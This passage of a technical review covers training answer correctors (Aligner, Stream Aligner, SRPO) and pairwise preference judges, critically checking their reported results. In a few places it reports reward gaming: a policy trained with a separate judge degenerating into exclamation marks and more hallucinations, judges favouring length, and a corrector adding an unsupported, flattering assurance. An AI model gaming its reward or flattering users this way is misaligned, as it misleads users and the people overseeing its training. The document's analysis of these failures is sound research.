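share of right final answers = c × k + (1 − c) × f

Correction helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. Suppose the corrector fixes half of the wrong drafts. If 40% of all drafts are right, it can spoil up to 75% of those before it does net harm, but if 95% are right, the limit falls to 2.6%. If every draft in the training data is a rejected response, the loss above does not train the corrector to leave right drafts unchanged.

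### Learning to copy before correcting

Ji, Chen and colleagues built the best-known model of this kind in *Aligner* (2024). They collected 27,000 questions and had several Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 models answer them. GPT-4, human annotators and Llama-2-70B-Chat then revised the answers. Ji, Chen and colleagues instructed both revising models to make as few changes as possible, and none if an answer was already harmless. This produced about 50,000 triples of question, answer and correction.

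Training is ordinary SFT with a different input. The template contains the question, the draft, and an instruction to edit the pair to make it more helpful and harmless. Ji and colleagues trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters in two stages, starting with a warm-up in which the model learns to copy the draft, then training it to produce the correction. The warm-up improved the final results, though they found the best amount of copying data hard to determine.

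The justification for the loss also shows why copying matters. The probability that the two models together produce y+ is a sum over all possible drafts, so it is at least as large as the term for the draft in the training data. Lowering the correction loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the SFT loss of the combined system.

Suppose a model drafts "Canberra" 40% of the time, "Sydney" 50% and some other city 10%. The corrector changes "Sydney" to "Canberra" 90% of the time and the other cities to "Canberra" 50% of the time. Corrected "Sydney" drafts alone make 45% of the final answers right. If the corrector also keeps "Canberra" 95% of the time, 88% of the final answers are right. If it has only learned to name a different city and keeps "Canberra" 5% of the time, 52% are right. The loss on the "Sydney" pair is the same in both cases.

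### Aligner's results

A trained corrector needs only text, so it can revise answers from any model, including one available only through an API. Ji and colleagues tested theirs on answers from 11 models. GPT-4 and human raters compared each corrected answer with its draft, and the score is the corrected answers' wins minus losses, as a percentage of all comparisons. The table gives some results for the 7-billion-parameter corrector. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA are sets of questions about harmful topics.

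| Model that wrote the draft | Empathy | BeaverTails, helpful | BeaverTails, harmless | HarmfulQA, helpful | HarmfulQA, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27.7 | 18.6 | 25.8 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| Claude 2 | 90.4 | 58.4 | 30.3 | 69.4 | 42.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | 99.4 | 34.9 | 47.0 | 38.2 | 70.7 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 95.0 | 5.2 | 2.4 | −6.6 | 4.1 |
| Average of all 11 | 82.5 | 27.6 | 21.2 | 16.1 | 26.4 |

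The 68.9% helpfulness gain in the paper's abstract is an average of the scores for empathy and for summarizing dialogues. The average gain on the two safety datasets is 21.9%, which is the better guide for most uses. The gains also shrink when the drafts are already good. For example, Llama-2-70B-Chat had already had extensive safety training, and its answers barely changed in harmlessness and became less helpful on HarmfulQA.

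A high score may also reflect the raters' taste. Claude 2's short answers became 3.4 times as long on average after correction, and Claude 2 had the largest helpfulness gains in the table. Answers from the Llama 2 chat models became shorter, so length can't explain every high score. The paper's own example of a user who had built a shelf from odd parts is more worrying. Llama-2-70B-Chat congratulated the user and offered help with the shelf's stability. The 13-billion-parameter corrector kept most of this but added an unsupported assurance that the shelf would be sturdy and a long, rambling sentence about offering support. On prompts of this type, that corrector scored 94.6 when correcting Llama-2-70B-Chat's answers.

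Training a corrector isn't always better than prompting a model to criticize and revise its own answer. With GPT-4, self-criticism raised helpfulness by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% for the 7-billion-parameter corrector, but the corrector raised harmlessness more (26.9% against 15.3%). With Alpaca2-7B, a much weaker model, the corrector improved both more than self-criticism did.

The extra compute needed to generate a correction depends on the relative sizes of the two models. If drafts and corrections are equally long, a 7-billion-parameter corrector adds about a tenth to the compute for generating text with a 70-billion-parameter model, but doubles it for a model of its own size. The user also has to wait for the whole draft before seeing the first corrected word. In return, the developer trains the corrector only once. Ji and colleagues estimate that running DPO on a 70-billion-parameter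 model takes 11.25 times the resources needed to train the corrector.

A developer can avoid the second generation by training the first model on the corrected answers. When Ji and colleagues did this with SFT on Alpaca-7B, helpfulness on the safety datasets rose by 14.0% and harmlessness by 63.7%. DPO on the same data, with the drafts as rejected responses, raised harmlessness by 57.1% but lowered helpfulness by 51.3%. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop in helpfulness to cautious answers with little information. Likelihood displacement may also have contributed, because drafts and corrections tend to be similar.

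### Correcting one sentence at a time

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shortens the wait by correcting each sentence as soon as it is finished. The first model writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the first model continues from the corrected text. The corrector is again trained with SFT on the correction, now given the question, the answer so far and the draft sentence. In one mathematics example, a model converted the base-12 number 1531 to 2989, and the corrector changed this to the right value, 2485. Fixing an error immediately keeps the next steps from building on it, but a bad correction would also carry forward.

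On mathematics problems with known answers, an 8-billion-parameter corrector raised the accuracy of Llama-3-70B-Instruct by 3.5 points, or about 25 of the 700 test questions. It raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 11.3 points, and a 2-billion-parameter corrector raised it by 6.1 points in about half the time. In a separate comparison on the smaller Llama model, Stream Aligner raised accuracy by 5.8 points and DPO by 0.3, while SFT lowered it by 0.5. The DPO and SFT models ran without a corrector, so this comparison favours Stream Aligner.

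The results for general questions are much less reliable. The table shows the scores after different numbers of correction rounds when a 2-billion-parameter corrector is applied to Llama-2-70B-Chat's responses.

| Rounds | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 63.2 | 76.1 | 62.7 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 27.9 | 9.9 |
| Harmless | −29.2 | 9.7 | −13.0 | −12.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 22.2 |

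The paper's headline figures, 41.2% and 36.0%, come from round 7, which had the best harmlessness score. One round earlier, the corrected answers were more harmful than the originals. Lou and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to unstable evaluation. If all 700 test prompts counted, the standard error would be at most 3.8 points, so chance in the choice of prompts can't explain a 48-point jump.

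Lou and colleagues' comparison with Aligner is also doubtful. They give it scores of 21.3 and 7.2, identical to the earlier paper's scores for the 2-billion-parameter Aligner on HarmfulQA, but they describe a different set of test prompts.

Stream Aligner's speed advantage is clearer. With models of the same size, it took a tenth as long as Aligner to produce the first token and 80% as long per token.

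### Why ordinary preference pairs make poor corrections

In both projects, the researchers created corrections for specific drafts. An ordinary preference pair usually contains two independent answers, which may differ in outline, style and facts. If the rejected response is a short list of restaurants and the chosen one is an essay on French cooking, nothing in the list helps predict the essay. The model can reduce the loss by ignoring the draft and learning to answer the question directly, which is ordinary SFT with a longer input. Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to training revision by SFT in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*.

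A developer can check whether the model uses the draft by measuring the likelihood of held-out chosen responses twice, once with the real draft in the context and once with a draft for another question. If the two likelihoods are nearly equal, the model isn't using the draft.

A second problem is that the draft in a preference pair is always the answer labeled worse, so the training data has no examples of drafts that should be left unchanged. Adding examples in which y+ is both draft and target provides them, but "chosen" only means better than the alternative, so some of these examples will train the model to preserve mistakes.

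Ordinary pairs can still be useful. Ji and colleagues also trained correctors directly on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback and used them to correct Alpaca-7B's answers. With HH-RLHF, the corrected answers scored 5.6% higher on helpfulness and 30.9% higher on harmlessness than answers from Alpaca-7B trained by DPO. With UltraFeedback, they scored 27.2% and 6.1% higher. These results don't show that the correctors learned to edit, because a corrector that ignored the draft and simply answered better than Alpaca-7B would also score well.

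### Learning to answer and revise together

Self-improving robust preference optimization (SRPO), the method of Choi and colleagues, uses ordinary pairs but replaces SFT with a comparison. It involves two policies. The generator p(y | x) writes a draft, and the reviser q(y′ | x, y) turns it into a new response. The objective is

min over p, max over q: average of P(y′ beats y | x) − β × KL(q ‖ q_ref) + β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

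The average is over drafts from the generator and revisions from the reviser. Maximizing the objective trains the reviser to write responses that people would prefer to the draft, while minimizing it trains the generator to write drafts that even the best reviser can improve only a little. The KL terms keep both policies close to their reference models.

As with DPO, the problem has an exact solution. The best reviser is

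q*(y′ | x, y) = q_ref(y′ | x, y) × exp(P(y′ beats y | x)/β) / Z(x, y)

where Z(x, y) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is large when the reviser can easily find something better than y. The best generator is proportional to p_ref(y | x) / Z(x, y), so it avoids drafts that are easy to improve.

In practice one language model plays both roles, depending on whether its prompt contains a draft. Let G(y) be the model's log-likelihood gain over the reference model when it answers with y, and R(y′ | y) the same gain when it revises y into y′. The training loss combines two parts:

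L_joint = (β × [R(y+ | y−) + G(y+) − R(y− | y+) − G(y−)] − 1)²

L_revise = (½ − β × [R(y+ | y−) − R(y− | y−)])² + (½ − β × [R(y+ | y+) − R(y− | y+)])²

L = (1 − α) × L_joint + α × L_revise

Without the R terms, L_joint would be an IPO loss, with a target of 1/β for the margin. L_revise covers both ways a corrector can fail. Its first term favours the better response over a copy of the bad draft, and its second favours a copy of the good draft over the worse response. SRPO therefore gets its copying examples from the same pairs, without a warm-up. (Two of the paper's intermediate formulas swap the generator's two probabilities. The training loss has them in the right places.)

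The full loss needs six likelihoods per pair instead of DPO's two, and four of them come from sequences that contain two responses. With an 800-token prompt and 200-token responses, the model processes 6,800 tokens per pair instead of 2,000, unless the program shares some of the computation.

### Does the solution depend on where the data came from?

Choi and colleagues claim that SRPO's solution is "completely independent" of the policy that generated the responses in the dataset. The formulas above are consistent with this, since they contain only preferences and reference models. They argue that DPO and IPO evaluate a response by how well it does against the other responses in the dataset, so changing the source of those responses changes the result.

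One experiment compared DPO, IPO and SRPO using three possible responses, A, B and C. A beats B 99% of the time, C beats A 70% of the time and C beats B 75% of the time. One dataset sampled all three equally, and the other sampled B 70% of the time. DPO and IPO favoured C with the first dataset but A with the second, where the common response was B, which A almost always beats. SRPO favoured C with both.

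The table shows the probabilities calculated from the formulas at β = 1. The last row uses SRPO's objective with a different reference reviser. The reference reviser in the original test gave each response a probability of one third.

| Method | Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Equal sampling | 36.2% | 25.7% | 38.2% |
| IPO | B sampled 70% of the time | 39.2% | 25.6% | 35.2% |
| SRPO | Either dataset, uniform reference reviser | 35.5% | 25.7% | 38.8% |
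| SRPO | Either dataset, reference reviser gives B 70% | 38.4% | 25.8% | 35.8% |

With the skewed reference reviser, SRPO also switches to A, for much the same reason as IPO. So its solution no longer depends directly on the dataset's source, but it does depend on what the reference model tends to write when revising. If a developer first fine-tunes that model on responses from the same source as the preference data, the source can still influence the solution.

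The independence claim also requires data that cover every relevant pair of responses, enough labels to estimate each preference, and a model flexible enough to fit them all. How often each pair appears doesn't matter if the fit is perfect, but otherwise frequent pairs have more influence on the remaining errors. Real datasets often fall far short of these conditions, with only one pair per prompt and one label per pair.

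Under equally ideal conditions, DPO's solution is also independent of the source if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The three-response test uses preferences that violate this model: A beats B 99% of the time, C beats A 70% of the time, and C beats B 75% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two rates imply that C beats B 99.6% of the time. SRPO's real advantage is that it can represent preferences like these.

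Another weakness of the test is that it sets α to 0, which omits L_revise. Many solutions then minimize the loss equally well, including one in which the generator is identical to the reference model and the reviser accounts for all the preferences. The loss alone therefore can't explain why the generator settled on C. Any α strictly between 0 and 1 removes this ambiguity.

### SRPO against DPO and IPO

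Choi and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. On new Reddit posts, SRPO did best after four revisions, but its lead over DPO and IPO was modest. On news articles, which were not in the preference data, it won 90% of comparisons after five revisions, 15 percentage points more than DPO.

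The news test shows useful generalization, but it doesn't test the theory, because it changes the prompts and the independence claim is about the source of the responses to a given prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the article is about objects on graves, but the summaries from both baselines, DPO and IPO, describe a court case about speeding points. Either the table contains a mix-up or those models failed badly on some articles.

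Revising did not help models trained with DPO or IPO, as expected, since neither method trains a model to revise. In several examples, their revisions repeat the draft word for word. For SRPO, training with L_revise alone came close to the best results, while training with L_joint alone did not. Conditioning on a draft seems to matter more than the joint objective on which the method's theory is based.

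A second experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback pairs and tested it on the 500 difficult prompts of Arena-Hard. SRPO's win rate against Meta's instruction-tuned version peaked at 56% after one revision and fell with further revisions. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred SRPO in direct comparisons.

| Opponent | Both without revision | Both after one revision |
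|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.7% | 67.5% |
| IPO | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| SimPO | 63.1% | 74.9% |

With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 2 points, so the first drafts of SRPO, DPO and IPO are hard to tell apart. The gaps after revision are larger, but they reflect both SRPO's improvement and the harm that revising can do to models not trained to revise. A fairer test would compare SRPO's revised answer with DPO's first draft, or with the better of two DPO drafts so that both methods generate the same amount of text.

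Cohere, where SRPO originated, has since used it alongside conventional preference methods to train a released model, as described in the technical report *Command A* (2025). *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Synergistic Training-Inference Optimization* (2025) also aims to train a model to sample a better second answer given the question and its own first answer.

### Detecting copying and harmful rewriting

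A single win rate doesn't show how often a corrector improves answers and how often it makes them worse. A net score of +20% could mean that 20% of answers improved and the rest stayed the same, or that 60% improved and 40% got worse. Developers should therefore sort held-out drafts into good and bad before correction, then count how many in each group the corrector improves, leaves unchanged or makes worse.

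Edit distance helps show whether a model is copying drafts or rewriting them. Ji and colleagues divide the number of token edits between draft and correction by the length of the draft. A value near zero for every draft means the model only copies, and a high value for every draft means it rewrites regardless of quality. A useful corrector edits good drafts lightly and bad drafts more heavily.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) contains an example of indiscriminate rewriting. It appears to use text overlap to decide whether a corrector changed a draft, and then checks whether the changed drafts were the harmful ones. If its scores are F1, precision, recall and accuracy, as their arithmetic suggests, they imply these rates of rewriting:

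| Corrector | BeaverTails, harmful drafts | BeaverTails, harmless drafts | SafeRLHF, harmful drafts | SafeRLHF, harmless drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w2s-aligner | 85% | 31% | 87% | 59% |
| ethical-aligner | 99% | nearly 100% | 99% | 98% |

The second corrector rewrites almost everything, so its high recall isn't evidence that it can recognize harm. Rewriting a harmless draft doesn't necessarily make it worse, but each rewrite could introduce an error.

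One safeguard is to give the corrector an explicit option to leave the draft alone. The corrector in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) returns an empty string when a draft is harmless and a corrected version otherwise. When the string is empty, a program can pass on the original text exactly, so the corrector doesn't have to generate the answer again and risk copying errors.

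Another check is to score both versions. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) allows up to five rounds of refinement and keeps the final version only if it scores higher than the original. Its refinement prompt describes every solution as wrong or incomplete, which could lead a model to change a correct one, so the check is important there. But the check is only as reliable as the score, and a scorer that gives long or warm answers higher scores would have accepted the reassurance about the shelf.

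## Training judges that read both responses together

A judge is a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Developers use judges to check whether a correction improved a draft, to label preference pairs for DPO, and to supply rewards while a policy generates new responses. Like a policy during training, a judge can read the two responses separately or in one sequence.

A standard reward model scores each response alone, and developers train it on the difference between the two scores, with the same Bradley–Terry loss that DPO applies to its margin. A pair judge reads the prompt and both responses together and predicts the preference directly. The judge in *LiPO* (2024) receives a conversation followed by two answers labelled A and B, and outputs "A" or "B". *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) notes that the best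 possible judge under this kind of loss outputs the true probability that people prefer one response to the other.

### What joint reading adds and what it costs

If two long solutions to a physics problem are identical except that one uses 9.8 where the other uses 98, a judge that reads both can attend from one number to the other and base its verdict on that difference. A reward model scores each solution separately, so it has to detect the error without that comparison.

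A pair judge can also represent cyclic preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These can arise when people care about accuracy in one comparison and tone in another. A reward model that scores each response separately gets at most two of the three pairs right, because no scores can satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

Reading both responses together has produced modest measured gains in accuracy. *SLiC-HF* (2023) reports 73.23% for a pair judge and 71.34% for a reward model, both built on the same language model and tested on human comparisons of summaries. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), which used generated images of vehicles in driving scenes, the corresponding figures were 95% and 91%. But in *J1* (2025), judges that scored single responses beat pair judges when a verdict counted only if it was right with the two responses shown in both orders.

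Comparing every pair also takes a lot of compute for large groups. According to *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), k responses need up to k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, but only k separate scores. A group of four needs up to 6 comparisons and a group of sixteen up to 120, or 240 if the judge reads each pair in both orders. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, therefore usually prefers separate scores for reinforcement learning and large-scale filtering. In training *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), a small released model, the judge compared each new response with a single reference answer, so the number of comparisons grew only linearly with the number of responses. The reward was based only on whether the response won, so it couldn't distinguish a narrow win from a large one.

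### Verdicts that depend on order

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) traces order effects to causal attention and position encoding. The judge can attend to the first response while reading the second, but not the other way around, so swapping their order can change its verdict.

Suppose a judge reads response A first and gives it a 0.62 chance of being better than response B. When B comes first, the judge gives B a 0.47 chance, which leaves 0.53 for A. A wins in both orders, but its average chance is (0.62 + 0.53)/2 = 0.575, lower than in the first order. If the judge had instead given B a 0.55 chance in the second order, A's chance would have been 0.45, and the judge would have preferred whichever response came first.

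Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders makes the result independent of order, but it requires a second pass and can't add information the judge lacks. *OSCAR* (2026) reports on a judge that picked the first response in more than 99% of judgments when it saw pairs in both orders, so averaging its verdicts would produce a tie almost every time.

That judge is an extreme case, but order effects are common. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often a verdict failed to reverse when the two answers were swapped. It failed to 76.2% of the time for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These were general models prompted to judge, but specialized training doesn't always solve the problem. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*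 (2026), a trained judge called RRM-7B scored either 75.8 or 29.6 on the same instruction-following test, depending on the order of the answers.

Average accuracy can hide verdicts that flip when the two responses are swapped. *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that a pair with a flipped verdict counts as exactly 50% correct when both orders enter the average. If a judge is consistent on 60% of pairs and right on 80% of those, its average accuracy is 68%, but it is right in both orders on only 48% of pairs. In policy training, such a judge can reward A over B at one step and B over A at another.

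When a judge labels preference pairs, a flipped verdict is a useful warning that the label may be wrong. The four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) agreed with the reference label on 60–69% of pairs with stable verdicts, but on only 47–51% of pairs whose verdict flipped. A developer with plenty of data could discard the pairs with flipped verdicts.

The simplest remedy during training is to randomize the order. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) goes further by putting both orders of each pair in the same batch and adding a term that encourages symmetric verdicts. The Nanbeige developers used a penalty of this kind:

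(f(A, B) + f(B, A))²

Here f is the predicted advantage of the response that comes first, so a symmetric judge has a penalty of zero. If f is the log-odds, the judge in the worked example has f values of 0.49 and −0.12 for the two orders, and its penalty is 0.14. A judge that calls every pair a tie also has a penalty of zero, so this term is useful only alongside the preference loss.

A mask that stops the responses from attending to each other, as in a masked joint sequence, removes the cause. Amit (2026) tested this in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* on tasks where a model chooses among several actions. The table gives accuracy and the share of choices that changed with the order of the actions, both in percent.

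| Model | Accuracy, ordinary attention | Accuracy, masked | Flips, ordinary attention | Flips, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.38 | 84.66 | 8.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.84 | 84.96 | 18.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 91.05 | 92.22 | 7.2 | 0.7 |

The masked version also restarted the position numbers for each candidate. On the Gemma model, masking alone reduced flips only to 3.8%, and restarting the numbers alone raised them to 12.2%. Amit ran each condition once, so the small differences in accuracy mean little, but there is no sign that the models needed to compare candidates directly. Direct comparison may matter more for judging two similar essays than for choosing an action.

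Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeciForm* that sorting the candidates into a fixed order before the model reads them also eliminates flips. They therefore compared masking with a sorted joint input, and report that masking gave better predictions. Sorting makes verdicts repeatable, but they can still be unfair. If a judge favours the first response and the program sorts alphabetically, an answer that begins with "Actually" has an advantage over one that begins with "Yes".

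### Cyclic preferences from separate readings

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, object to judges that read concatenated responses for three reasons: the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses, the verdict depends on the order of the responses even after training on shuffled pairs, and the choice of template and output is arbitrary. Their alternative, the General Preference Model (GPM), reads each response separately but represents it as a vector instead of a single score.

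In the simplest version, each response has two coordinates, a and b, and the log-odds that response i beats response j are

s(i, j) = aᵢbⱼ − aⱼbᵢ

Swapping i and j changes only the sign, so the two probabilities add up to one. If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a as the reward.

Letting both coordinates vary makes cycles possible. If A, B and C lie on a circle of radius 1, at 0°, 120° and 240°, then s(A, B), s(B, C) and s(C, A) all equal sin 120° = 0.866, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 70%. The full model uses several pairs of coordinates and weights them according to the prompt. To compare sixteen responses, it runs the language model sixteen times, once per response, and then computes the 120 comparisons by multiplying short vectors.

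With enough coordinates, such vectors can represent any table of preferences among a finite set of responses. But they don't let the model reread one response in light of another, so in the physics example, each vector must already contain the information that distinguishes 9.8 from 98.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPM and the Bradley–Terry model on cyclic preferences, using four small datasets of 216 to 363 instances built from UltraFeedback's ratings. They linked responses by different criteria, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. GPM reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets, and the Bradley–Terry model reached between 50.0% and 62.9%. No set of scores can exceed 67% on cycles of three, so 62.9% is close to the maximum, although the paper describes the Bradley–Terry results as similar to random guessing. The test shows that GPM can fit cycles, but not that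 cycles are common in human preferences, because the datasets were built to contain them.

On RewardBench, a general test of judges, GPM's best average with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was 82.29%, compared with 74.85% for Bradley–Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, GPM's lead was smaller, at 91.90% to 90.56%. Some GPM variants of that size, without normalizing the vectors or weighting by prompt, scored slightly below Bradley–Terry, so the small gain depends on design details. None of these experiments includes a pair judge, so they don't directly test the objections to joint reading.

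Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of judge to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with two methods, self-play preference optimization (SPPO) and their own general preference optimization (GPO). Both methods sample several responses to a prompt and raise the likelihood of those that do well against the others. SPPO measures how well a response does by its probability of winning, and GPO by the score s. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results after three rounds, with Bradley–Terry (BT) and GPM judges.

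| Judge size and method | Win rate, BT | Win rate, GPM | Length-corrected, BT | Length-corrected, GPM | Answer length, BT | Answer length, GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12 | 45.61 | 40.01 | 36.06 | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.20 | 48.25 | 42.21 | 37.74 | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92 | 41.64 | 42.55 | 39.45 | 1,948 | 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.56 | 41.54 | 40.37 | 38.98 | 1,969 | 3,249 |

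GPM has a higher raw win rate than Bradley–Terry in every row, but a lower length-corrected one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their judge may better recognize the value of comprehensive answers. A simpler explanation is that it rewards length, as the evaluator also does. When they normalized GPO's updates by response length and ran one round with the 2B judges, the length-corrected scores were practically equal, at 45.55 for GPM and 45.51 for Bradley–Terry.

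### Scoring several responses in one pass

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, do let the judge read the responses together, but they get a score for each one from a single pass. Their judges handle prompts with images or video. The input consists of the prompt and all N responses, with a separator between responses. A small network turns the model's hidden state at the last token of each response into a score, and training minimizes

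L = −log [exp(r_best) / (exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_N))]

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry loss, except that each score can depend on earlier responses but not later ones. The judge can still express any preference between two responses, including preferences that form a cycle, because r₂ can depend on the first response. Yang and colleagues shuffled the responses during training but don't report testing whether the trained judge's choices change with the order. Averaging over every order of four responses would take 24 passes, which would cancel the compute saved by judging them together.

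As with masked joint sequences, the savings grow with prompt length and the number of responses. With two responses, joint scoring was about 1.9 times as fast as separate scoring. With four, it was up to 3.9 times as fast for video and about 2.0 times as fast for images. A masked sequence would save the same number of tokens, so the speedup is not a reason to let the responses attend to each other.

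The most relevant accuracy comparison is by Yang and colleagues, who trained joint and separate judges from the same two base models and, by their description, on the same 73,000 samples. With Molmo2-4B, the joint judge averaged 64.8% over six benchmarks and the separate judge 54.0%. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, and each judge scored higher on three benchmarks.

The large Molmo gap is probably not all due to joint reading. Without any judge training, Molmo2-4B averaged 59.7% when asked to compare responses. The separate judge scored below this starting model, which suggests its training went badly. The losses also differ. The joint judge learns to pick the best of up to N responses, while the separate one learns from pairs, though it could use the same N-way loss. In the Qwen comparison, the joint judge's scores match those of the version in the paper's main results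 on five of six benchmarks. That version may have trained on the full 436,000 samples, in which case even the 2.1-point gap would overstate the benefit of joint reading.

Yang and colleagues then used each kind of judge to train Molmo2-4B as a policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt, here four, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The WildVision score is a win rate, the LLaVA-Bench score comes from a GPT-4 judge, and the MMHal score is a 0–6 rating that penalizes invented details.

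| Policy | WildVision | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 54.6 | 92.4 | 3.98 |
| With the joint judge | 60.2 | 97.0 | 4.25 |
| With the separate judge | 55.8 | 91.6 | 4.17 |

The row for the separate judge shows the best of four configurations. In one of the others, the policy answered every prompt with exclamation marks, and in another its hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. Yang and colleagues conclude that comparative rewards avoid this instability.

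Trying four configurations makes the baseline stronger than a single run would, but none of them used the joint run's settings. The joint run trained all the weights outside the vision component, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a KL coefficient of 0.05. The reported separate run used LoRA, half the learning rate and a KL coefficient of 0.02. Both failed runs also used a KL coefficient of 0.02, and a weaker KL penalty makes it easier for a policy to exploit a judge's mistakes. The fourth run, with a KL coefficient of 0.5 and a much lower learning rate, was more stable but scored only 53.4 on WildVision.

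Even with identical settings, a less accurate judge would probably train a worse policy, however it reads the responses. The experiment therefore supports this joint judge over this separate one, but it doesn't show that joint reading caused the difference. Comparing the joint judge with a version masked to read each response separately, with the same data, loss and policy settings, would test this.
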